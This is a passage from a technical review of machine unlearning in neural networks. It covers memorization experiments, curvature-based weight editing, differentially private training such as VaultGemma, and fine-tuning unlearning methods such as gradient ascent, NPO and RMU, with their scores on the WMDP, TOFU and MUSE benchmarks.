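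This experiment is closer to deliberate removal than a cap on all memorization would be, because the researchers removed only the examples they chose. The classifier got worse almost entirely on images that resembled the removed ones. But an image classifier has little opportunity to combine facts, so the result may not carry over to a language model that uses one fact to answer many different questions.

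### The same test on text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on language tasks. When models judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. Zheng and Jiang saw the same pattern when models sorted questions by topic and when they judged whether one sentence followed from another.

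To save computation, the researchers estimated the scores with a formula instead of retraining models. The formula approximates how the model's prediction on an example would change if that example counted slightly less in training.

The most memorized film reviews tended to have wording at odds with their verdict. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 15% in the least memorized tenth. A model has to memorize such a review because its wording suggests the wrong verdict, which is different from storing an obscure fact. One example from the sentence-pair task is closer to a fact, because a model had to treat "keyboard" and "piano" as equivalent to get it right, and that pair of words occurred only twice in the training data.

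Even so, the models in these experiments had already learned English in pretraining. Zheng and Jiang removed examples only from the small fine-tuning dataset, so they did not test the removal of facts learned in pretraining.

### Suppressing memorization during training

Researchers can also test what memorization contributes by keeping all the examples but making them hard for the network to memorize. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label and attached an extra output layer that learned to predict this label from the network's internal representation of the image. Because random labels are unrelated to what a picture shows, the extra layer can succeed only if the representation retains details that distinguish one image from another.

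On ImageNet, the extra layer learned about 70% of the random labels, even though there were 100,000 possible labels and the rest of the network had trained only on the real labels. Becker and colleagues suppressed memorization by adding a penalty that adjusted the rest of the network whenever the extra layer succeeded in learning the random labels.

The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class. The loss was smaller on a version of CIFAR-100 without the near-duplicates shared between its training and test sets, so those duplicates caused part of it. The benefit on ImageNet disappeared when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the dataset.

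The clearest evidence about rare cases comes from ImageNet-LT, a smaller version of ImageNet in which many classes have few training images. When a penalty suppressed memorization, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose. The penalty was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full ImageNet, so the network might have learned some of the small classes with a weaker one.

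These results support the first premise of the conflict argument, that accuracy on rare cases requires memorization. The premise has limits, though, since accuracy rose when data were plentiful. The results are weak evidence about deliberate removal because the penalty applied to every image.

Becker and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.08 between the new measure and the memorization score on CIFAR-100. An image can leave distinctive traces in a network even if the network would have classified it correctly without them, and its memorization score is then low.

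The study also found that suppressing memorization in one layer can shift it to earlier layers. When the penalty applied only to the last of the network's 12 layers, extra output layers attached to layers 2 to 6 learned more of the random labels than before. Testing only the last layer would have overstated how much memorization had been removed.

### When rare features combine

One example can influence another without resembling it. When Zhou and colleagues had networks add up the values of three images, the test problems that combined two rare characters looked little like any training example.

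A network that scored each image separately had a test loss (average error) of 0.18 on these new combinations when it had memorized its training data. When a penalty on large weights prevented memorization, the test loss was 2.87, even though the training loss was still low, at 0.02 compared with 0.0004 for the network that memorized.

The network's design mattered more than the penalty. A network that mixed the three images starting in its first layer had a test loss of about 23, whether or not it had memorized the training data. Memorized features help with new combinations only when the model can recombine them.

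The penalty affected all of the network's weights, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing one rare character. But it suggests the damage could reach a wider set of cases than the look-alikes in CIFAR-100.

### Three possible outcomes

Triantafillou and colleagues use the memorization score and cross-influence to predict what happens when a model retrains without a forget set:

| Memorization score of the forget set | Cross-influence on other examples | Outcome | Illustration |
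|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nothing much changes | Ten of 400 documents about Krakatoa |
| High | Low | The model loses only those examples | A cat with the wrong label "chair" |
| High | High | Other predictions suffer too | A rare character that appears in many sums |

The conflict argument holds only if removing memorized examples, or the weights that hold them, worsens the model's other predictions on subjects the developer wants to keep.

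Unlearning requires some cross-influence, because the removal has to affect reworded questions on the same topic while leaving other topics alone. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, removing a training image worsened the model's predictions on other images, but nearly all of those were of the same narrow kind, so a developer trying to remove that kind would consider the result a success.

Scores for single examples poorly predict the effect of removing a whole topic. Each of the 400 Krakatoa documents has a score near zero, but removing all 400 might also remove some of the model's knowledge of tsunamis or the Dutch East Indies. The experiments with images and film reviews don't measure this damage, because none of them removed everything on a subject and then tested related subjects.

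### Finding memorized content in the weights

Retraining a large language model for every removal would take a lot of compute, so it would help to find the weights that hold the unwanted content and delete them, but they may not be in an obvious place. Feldman and Zhang tested whether image classifiers memorize mainly in their final layer. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on thousands of random subsets. Only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The earlier layers had already placed the memorized images close to others of their class, so the final layer had little left to memorize.

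Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, searched for memorized content by its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A small change in a high-curvature direction makes the model's predictions much worse, while even a large change has little effect if the curvature is close to zero.

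For a single memorized passage, curvature can be very high in some directions, because a slight change destroys the exact recall. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts shrinks these high values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction involved in English grammar has a curvature of 2 on each of 1,000 texts, so its average is also 2. Another direction, used to recall one passage, has a curvature of 500 on that passage and zero on the other 999 texts, so its average is only 0.5. Directions that many texts share therefore have higher average curvature, while those that serve one or two texts look almost flat.

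Calculating every curvature in a large model is impossible because the number of entries in the table of curvatures is the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two smaller matrices for each weight matrix W. Matrix A summarizes the signals that enter W, and matrix G summarizes how sensitive the model's predictions are to the signals that leave it. A yields input patterns v₁, v₂, … with strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, and G yields output patterns u₁, u₂, … with strengths λ₁, λ₂, …. Each pairing of an output pattern uᵢ with an input pattern vⱼ is a direction in the weights with approximate average curvature λᵢμⱼ.

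The weight matrix is a sum over these pairings:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

where Cᵢⱼ is the amount of each pairing that W contains. The edit ranks the pairings by λᵢμⱼ and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature. It then sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for all the others.

Merullo and colleagues applied this edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights and public training data. They measured curvature on about 20 million tokens and edited three of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature in each edited matrix. The edit itself requires no list of passages to forget, but they used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep.

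Before deleting anything, the researchers checked that memorized text activated the flatter directions more than ordinary text did. At one layer, passages the model could recite activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly, while ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly.

### What the edit removed

The edit had very different effects on different abilities:

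| Ability | Example | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Working out whether a compound statement is true | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | Trivia, with the relevant article supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | Trivia, from the weights alone | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic and school word problems | 66–74% |
| Recitation | Completing a memorized passage exactly | 3–16% |

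Both kinds of trivia test draw on the same benchmark, TriviaQA, so their results can be compared. Editing lowered the model's closed-book score from 78.0% to 64.8%, but its score with the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The edited model could still find answers in a passage, so most of the closed-book loss was probably a loss of stored facts.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. In a test of relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, accuracy on the most common relations changed by a few percentage points at most. On the rarest relation, between companies and their chief executives, it fell by 78% relative to the original model. The ranking by rarity is approximate because Merullo and colleagues took it from a related measure on an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

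The edited model's arithmetic errors are harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, it followed the same steps as the original model and correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized arithmetic results, or that exact calculation may depend on specialized directions that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, flat directions contain some precise skills as well as rare facts, so deleting them to remove knowledge would also damage those skills.

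The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose about 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84. On a harder set of exam questions, scores fell from 47.8% to 45.3% in biology, from 34.5% to 30.1% in health and from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry. A developer removing biological or chemical weapons knowledge would want to preserve the model's abilities in these subjects.

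Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, an existing method that learns which weights to switch off by training on examples of memorized and ordinary text. Balanced Subnet kept the closed-book TriviaQA score at 76.6% and reduced exact recitation of passages similar to its training examples from 99.9% to 6.0%. But the model still recited 60% of a separate set of historical quotations, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit. Perplexity rose by a similar amount under both methods, and Balanced Subnet often made the model produce nonsense when prompted with a memorized passage.

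Targeting thus spared far more factual knowledge but missed a kind of memorized text that was not on the list. But neither method aimed to make the model ignorant of a subject. Balanced Subnet may have scored high on trivia partly because it targeted word-for-word recitation, which a model can lose without losing the facts in the passage.

Some recitation also survived the curvature edit in a weaker form. Shifting the position of the text in the prompts doubled the average length of exact recitation, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The researchers don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

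The edit worked better on an image classifier that the researchers had trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. Afterward, the model gave the wrong label it had learned to 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Accuracy improved because the memorized content was mostly noise. In a language model, the same kind of deletion also removes true facts.

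### Rare facts or chosen facts

The OLMo result is encouraging for unlearning in one respect. The edit removed much of the model's recall but did less damage to its reasoning, so rare facts and reasoning depend on at least partly separate weights. Removing a rare fact therefore need not make a model worse at logic or reading.

But the edit sorted directions by how widely the model used them, regardless of subject. It would tend to delete both a rare laboratory detail and the name of an obscure company's chief executive. Dangerous knowledge that appears in many textbooks would tend to remain, as the common relations did. The drop in closed-book accuracy therefore comes from losing rare facts in general, much like the loss of accuracy in Feldman's theorem when a model doesn't memorize singletons. Removing only the dangerous facts could reduce accuracy far less, but this experiment didn't measure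 that.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, examined the same idea in networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so highest-curvature directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised both accuracies together, so no cut-off could separate the two.

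In a second experiment, with wrong labels on 10% of the photographs, Bernstein and colleagues got a cleaner separation when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images than when they included the mislabelled ones. They call what they do de-memorization and distinguish it from unlearning, writing that this kind of edit does not support the "fine-grained deletion of information required for unlearning."

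Unless training has assigned a topic to particular weights from the start, a developer needs some other way to pick out the dangerous facts. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) measure curvature on a preservation set, which represents the behaviour to keep, and allow changes only in directions that are nearly flat for that set. A forget set then determines which of the permitted changes to make. They report that their method balances forgetting and retention better than the methods they compared it with on TOFU and MUSE, two standard unlearning benchmarks.

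The method protects only what the preservation set represents. If that set is a sample of general text, it will lack most rare facts, and the loss will look flat along the directions that hold them. The method could then change the same kind of directions that Merullo and colleagues deleted, which hold both harmless and dangerous rare facts. Whether the harmless facts survive would depend on how precisely the forget set steers the change, and a retention test of common knowledge could fail to detect that they were lost.

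## Training that limits memorization of every record

A penalty like the one Becker and colleagues used discourages memorization but doesn't guarantee a limit on how much remains. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change the trained model. The limit applies to every record, whether or not the record is useful. If Feldman's theorem describes real models, training with differential privacy should make them less accurate, mostly on rare cases.

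### The guarantee

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. Suppose A is a training algorithm, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person's record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The standard definition of untraining uses the same kind of inequality to compare an edited model with a retrained one. Here the inequality compares a model trained on data that includes a record with one trained on the same data without it, and it must hold for every record before anyone asks for a deletion.

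A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could have any effect, and the model would learn nothing. δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. McKenna and colleagues set δ to about one divided by the number of records.

### Private gradient descent

In ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on that batch. The private version, usually called DP-SGD, works like this:

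1. Select a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each record.
2. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to the entry for each weight.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
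5. Use a program called a privacy accountant to work out the ε spent so far, given the noise, the batch size, the number of records and the number of steps.

Developers usually choose ε first and then calculate how much noise they need. Clipping limits what one record can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Privacy therefore depends on how large the noise is relative to one record's contribution, while learning depends on how large it is relative to the whole batch's. In a very large batch, a pattern that thousands of records share can stand out from noise that hides any one of them.

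There is a limit to how little noise a developer can use. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied one pass through shuffled data in M steps. They proved that privacy is weak unless

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

For 100,000 training steps, the noise threshold is about 0.21. Below it, an attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the data can get the rates of false alarms and misses both down to about 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold falls so slowly with more steps that halving it would take 10²⁰ steps. In the paper's experiments, this much noise already reduced accuracy considerably.

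The proof makes the standard worst-case assumption that an attacker sees every noisy update during training. Someone trying to extract dangerous knowledge normally has only the finished model, so some of the noise protects against an attack that matters little for unlearning.

### How much memorization the guarantee allows

The definition leads directly to a cap on the memorization score. Let p be the probability that a model is right on a record it trained on, and q the probability that it is right without that record. The score is p − q. Applied to the set of models that get the record right, the definition says that p ≤ e^ε q + δ, so q ≥ e^(−ε)(p − δ). Therefore

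p − q ≤ p(1 − e^(−ε)) + e^(−ε)δ ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + δ

Feldman states a looser cap, e^ε − 1 + δ, which exceeds 1 once ε passes about 0.7 and so no longer limits memorization. Applying the definition to wrong answers as well gives a tighter cap, 0.46 instead of 0.63 at ε = 1, but it also approaches 1 as ε grows.

The guarantee is much stricter for facts that are hard to guess. Suppose a person's birthday appears in only one record, and a model trained without that record guesses the birthday correctly one time in 365. The definition then limits the chance that a model trained with it guesses correctly to e^ε/365, plus a negligible δ.

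| ε | Cap on the memorization score | Highest chance of knowing the birthday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | No limit |

At ε = 0.1, no record can reach the memorization score of 0.5 that Feldman gives as an example threshold. At ε = 2, the general cap on the score looks weak, but the model still can't reliably learn an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from one record. Some dangerous details, such as an exact quantity in a procedure, may be about as hard to guess. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the noise may still keep the model from memorizing much.

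### Losses on rare groups

Early results on images fit the theory. Feldman cites experiments in which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues compared private and ordinary versions of the same models. The private version got 98% right on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it got 82.7%, compared with 92.8%. Their method transfers knowledge from one set of models to another and differs from the algorithm above, so these figures don't measure how much clipping and noise reduce accuracy.

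In other early work, Nicholas Carlini, Úlfar Erlingsson and Papernot rated each image by the strongest privacy at which a model could still classify it correctly. The images classified correctly only with the weakest privacy were outliers or unusual examples of their class, and the ratings correlated with people's judgements of how typical the images were.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, also found that private training reduces accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A private gender classifier did much worse on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was larger than in the ordinary model. They saw the same effect in other image tasks and in judging the sentiment of text. They traced it to both clipping and noise. A model tends to have large gradients on examples it still gets wrong, so clipping shrinks those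 gradients more. A small group also contributes few gradients to a batch, so noise hides more of what those gradients have in common.

Feldman's model predicts such differences. In the earlier example with 5,000 subpopulations, capping memorization scores at 0.5 reduced accuracy more with 10,000 examples than with 50,000, and the same gap appears between two groups of those sizes in one dataset. The cap also adds more error for groups with more subpopulations. If both groups supply 50,000 examples but one has 25,000 subpopulations, the cap adds 3.1 percentage points of error for that group, about twice as much as for the other. With ten possible labels, private training at ε ≈ 1.8 adds as much error as this cap.

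As Li and colleagues argue, privacy methods that suppress the memorization of noise also discard valid but unusual examples. A developer can't avoid this by choosing a better ε, because the same limit applies to noise and unusual examples.

### VaultGemma and the cost for language models

Private training is especially demanding for language models because it needs very large batches. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computation. For the same amount of computation, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Adding computation sometimes barely helps unless the developer also adds data or accepts weaker privacy.

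Google used a refined version of these predictions to build VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). It was the largest open-weight language model that had been trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person, a document or a fact. A long article fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Each sequence counts as a separate record, even when two are identical.

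The researchers tested for recitation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and comparing its output with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested recited some passages. However, the model was much less capable. The table compares its percentage of correct answers with those of Gemma 3, an ordinary model, and GPT-2, an older model from 2019.

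| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social common sense (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Closed-book trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The trivia score was 72% lower than Gemma 3's, by far the largest relative loss, and trivia is the test that depends most on stored facts. The other three tests are multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing, which makes their losses look smaller. Still, the pattern resembles a result from OLMo, where closed-book recall fell more than reasoning did after Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature directions.

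Gemma 3 is also a newer design than VaultGemma, which uses the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but is about twice VaultGemma's size. They had each model write encyclopedia articles from titles. They then split the articles into separate claims and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia.

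On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2, whose training data predates all of these Wikipedia articles, scored 39.1%. On recent AI products and related topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 2 49.4% and GPT-2 27.7%. VaultGemma had therefore learned a good deal about recent AI despite the privacy guarantee, but little of what the science articles could have added. No public comparison yet changes only the privacy guarantee while keeping the data, design and size constant.

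Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models tend to replace missing facts with false ones. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, on new articles. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims about AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%, but the share was 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The private models spread their probabilities over more possible next tokens, which makes a wrong one more likely. Private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage facts that the model had learned in its ordinary pretraining.

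No larger privately pretrained language model appears to have followed VaultGemma by late 2026. Google's later work includes tools for private fine-tuning, which McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) presented in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Private fine-tuning protects only the records used in it and leaves dangerous knowledge from pretraining in place.

### Topics that many records cover

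Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that under this guarantee the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

The guarantee allows this because it weakens as more records contain the same fact. If each record has a limit of ε, a group of k records has a limit of kε. (The δ term also grows, but it stays tiny in this example.) At VaultGemma's ε of 2, the model has at most a 2% chance of correctly guessing a birthday that appears in one sequence. With two sequences the limit rises to e⁴/365, or 15%, and with three there is no limit.

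That doesn't mean three sequences are enough to learn a fact. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, drawn from 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence came up about four times. Measured in units of the clipping limit, one sequence could push the weights in a given direction by a total of about 4 units. The noise in that direction had a standard deviation of 0.61 units per step. Because random steps partly cancel, it added up to about

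0.61 × √100,000 ≈ 190 units

About 50 sequences would have to push in the same direction to match the noise. This estimate is rough because it treats all steps as equally large and leaves out how the rest of training responds. But it shows how the noise can hide a fact even when the formal guarantee no longer ensures this.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Each fact appeared between one and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total.

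These numbers probably overstate how much repetition a large private model needs. Each pass over the invented facts had only 580 examples, and noise that hides one record does much more damage in a small dataset than in batches of half a million. VaultGemma had a stricter ε of 2 and still answered some trivia questions correctly.

Private training thus affects dangerous knowledge according to how many records contain it. It would tend to keep a model from learning a hazardous detail that appears in a single paper, along with harmless details that are equally rare. It would do little to stop the model from learning a hazardous method that hundreds of documents describe.

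A strongly private model can therefore need almost no untraining but a lot of unlearning. If someone asks to have one record removed, the developer can leave the model as it is, because training without that record would have produced nearly the same distribution of models. But Triantafillou and colleagues point out that unlearning the topic would still require a substantial change, since the model may have learned it well from other records.

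In principle, a developer could extend the guarantee to a whole topic by treating all the documents about it as one record and clipping their combined gradient. But the developer would first have to find those documents, and could then leave them out of the training data instead.

### Why the cost of privacy is not the cost of removal

VaultGemma's low trivia score and the larger accuracy losses for rare groups support the first premise of the conflict argument, that accuracy on rare cases requires memorization. This evidence is imperfect because noise also slows the learning of common patterns and the best private models are smaller, so some of the accuracy loss would remain even if the data had no long tail.

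The same results are much weaker evidence that removing dangerous knowledge lowers accuracy. Private training limits what a model can learn from each rare record, whatever its subject, while a developer removing one topic wants to keep all the others. In the Zipf example, dropping a few chosen singletons lowered accuracy far less than failing to fit any of them.

Unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of other subjects, because the knowledge it removes is already in the weights and may share them with those subjects. Private training avoids this damage by keeping rare facts out of the weights. The gap between VaultGemma and ordinary models doesn't measure that damage, so it can't be used to estimate or put an upper limit on the harm from removing one topic.

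## Unlearning after training: methods and benchmark scores

Developers usually have to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which they do by fine-tuning it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on such methods. It sorts the fine-tuning methods by whether the loss acts on the probability of particular texts, the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next). Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization act on the probability of texts, while representation misdirection acts on activations.

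### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse, applied to the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

L = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. Fine-tuning minimizes this loss, so it drives the probability of the forget text toward zero.

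Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. In a simple classifier, the push on the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. This factor is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the answer and rises to 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 1%. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers that are already improbable, and the weights keep changing. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

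Developers usually add a retain loss to gradient ascent to limit the damage, a combination known as gradient difference. Some damage remains because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, many tokens in a forget set are unrelated to the target knowledge. A virology paper, for example, is mostly ordinary English, and gradient ascent makes that English less probable too.

### Negative preference optimization

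Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the same aim but weakens the push as the model forgets. Its loss is

L = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

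At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and NPO makes the same change as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the factor falls to about 0.02 when the text's probability is a hundredth of its original value. With β close to zero, the factor stays near 1, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In their tests on data about invented authors, NPO gave reasonable results even when the forget set was half of the data, while earlier methods struggled when it was a tenth.

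### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP benchmark, also developed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's processing of the forget text partway through the network. RMU's loss follows the usual recipe of a forget loss plus α times a retain loss:

L = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

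h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes a token x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation for the same token. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, drawn once at the start, and c sets how far to push the activation along u.

The first part of the loss is smallest when every token of the forget text produces the same activation, c·u. That activation gives the later layers no information about the text. The second part starts at zero and grows if activations on the retain text drift from their original values. In the standard setup, the loss applies at layer 7, and only weights in layers 5 to 7 change.

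Li and colleagues first published a version called CUT, which computed the direction instead of choosing it at random. They gave the model prompts describing it as a novice or an expert in subjects such as bioterrorism, and used the difference between the resulting activations as the direction. The rest of the design was much the same.

### Three benchmarks

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in its first release. Specialists wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed anything they judged sensitive. An unlearning method succeeds if the model's score falls to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while its score on other subjects, usually measured with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 fields, stays about the same. Li and colleagues didn't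 try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

Two models got similar scores on the public biology questions and on 122 others withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the harmless public questions as proxies for more dangerous material, at least for multiple-choice questions.

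The biology forget set, however, consists of the papers that the specialists used to write the questions. The method therefore trains on the sources of the questions, though never on the questions themselves. A developer trying to remove real dangerous knowledge would first have to find the relevant documents.

TOFU tests the removal of facts about 200 fictitious authors, using 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors appear only in this dataset, researchers can train a comparison model without the removed authors. The forget set covers everything the model learned about them, so untraining and unlearning have nearly the same goal here.

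MUSE uses real prose. One version tests the removal of 889 BBC news articles, and the other tests the removal of four of the seven Harry Potter books. It measures recitation by having the model continue passages, and knowledge by having it answer questions about them.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested CUT on the open models Zephyr-7B (7 billion weights) and Yi-34B (34 billion). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

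| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
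| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models' scores on the proxy questions fell close to chance, and their overall MMLU scores dropped by only 1.5 and 3.9 points. None of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B came close to combining such low proxy scores with such small MMLU losses.

RMU has done less well in later tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, compared several methods on Zephyr-7B, including their own, UUE-L. UUE-L inserts small extra matrices into the middle layers and restricts them to changes that barely affect the activations for retain text.

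| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |

Gradient ascent reached the target on WMDP by lowering the model's accuracy to chance on everything. No method in the table both brought the biology score near 25% and kept MMLU anywhere near its original level.

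RMU did far worse here than its first version had on the same model in 2024. The MMLU figures may not be fully comparable, because Wang and colleagues focused on subjects close to biology and computing. The choice of settings also matters a great deal. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) tested about 2,400 settings across seven methods and compared the best general performance each method could keep at every level of forgetting. Comparing methods at only one setting each can change which one looks best.

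Their own method, PINT, makes the model's activations on forget text statistically independent of the next token, whereas RMU forces them all to one point. On Llama 3 70B, PINT lowered the cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU fell from 75.2% to 75.0%. This is the best result of the group, but only for cybersecurity. It also comes from a 2024 model far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

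On MUSE news articles, it was easier to stop a model from reciting the text than to remove its knowledge of the content. PINT could reduce word-for-word recall to the level of a model retrained without the articles while keeping 91% of the model's performance on retained material, compared with 68% for RMU. When Shkabrii and colleagues measured forgetting with questions about the articles' content, every method lost at least a third of the performance on retained material before it reached the retrained model's level.

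### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In the 2024 results, removal damaged harmless knowledge in subjects close to the target, where such damage should appear first. The losses were large enough that a medical student or a network administrator would notice them immediately. Zephyr-7B's score on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing, though its college biology score hardly changed. Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security.

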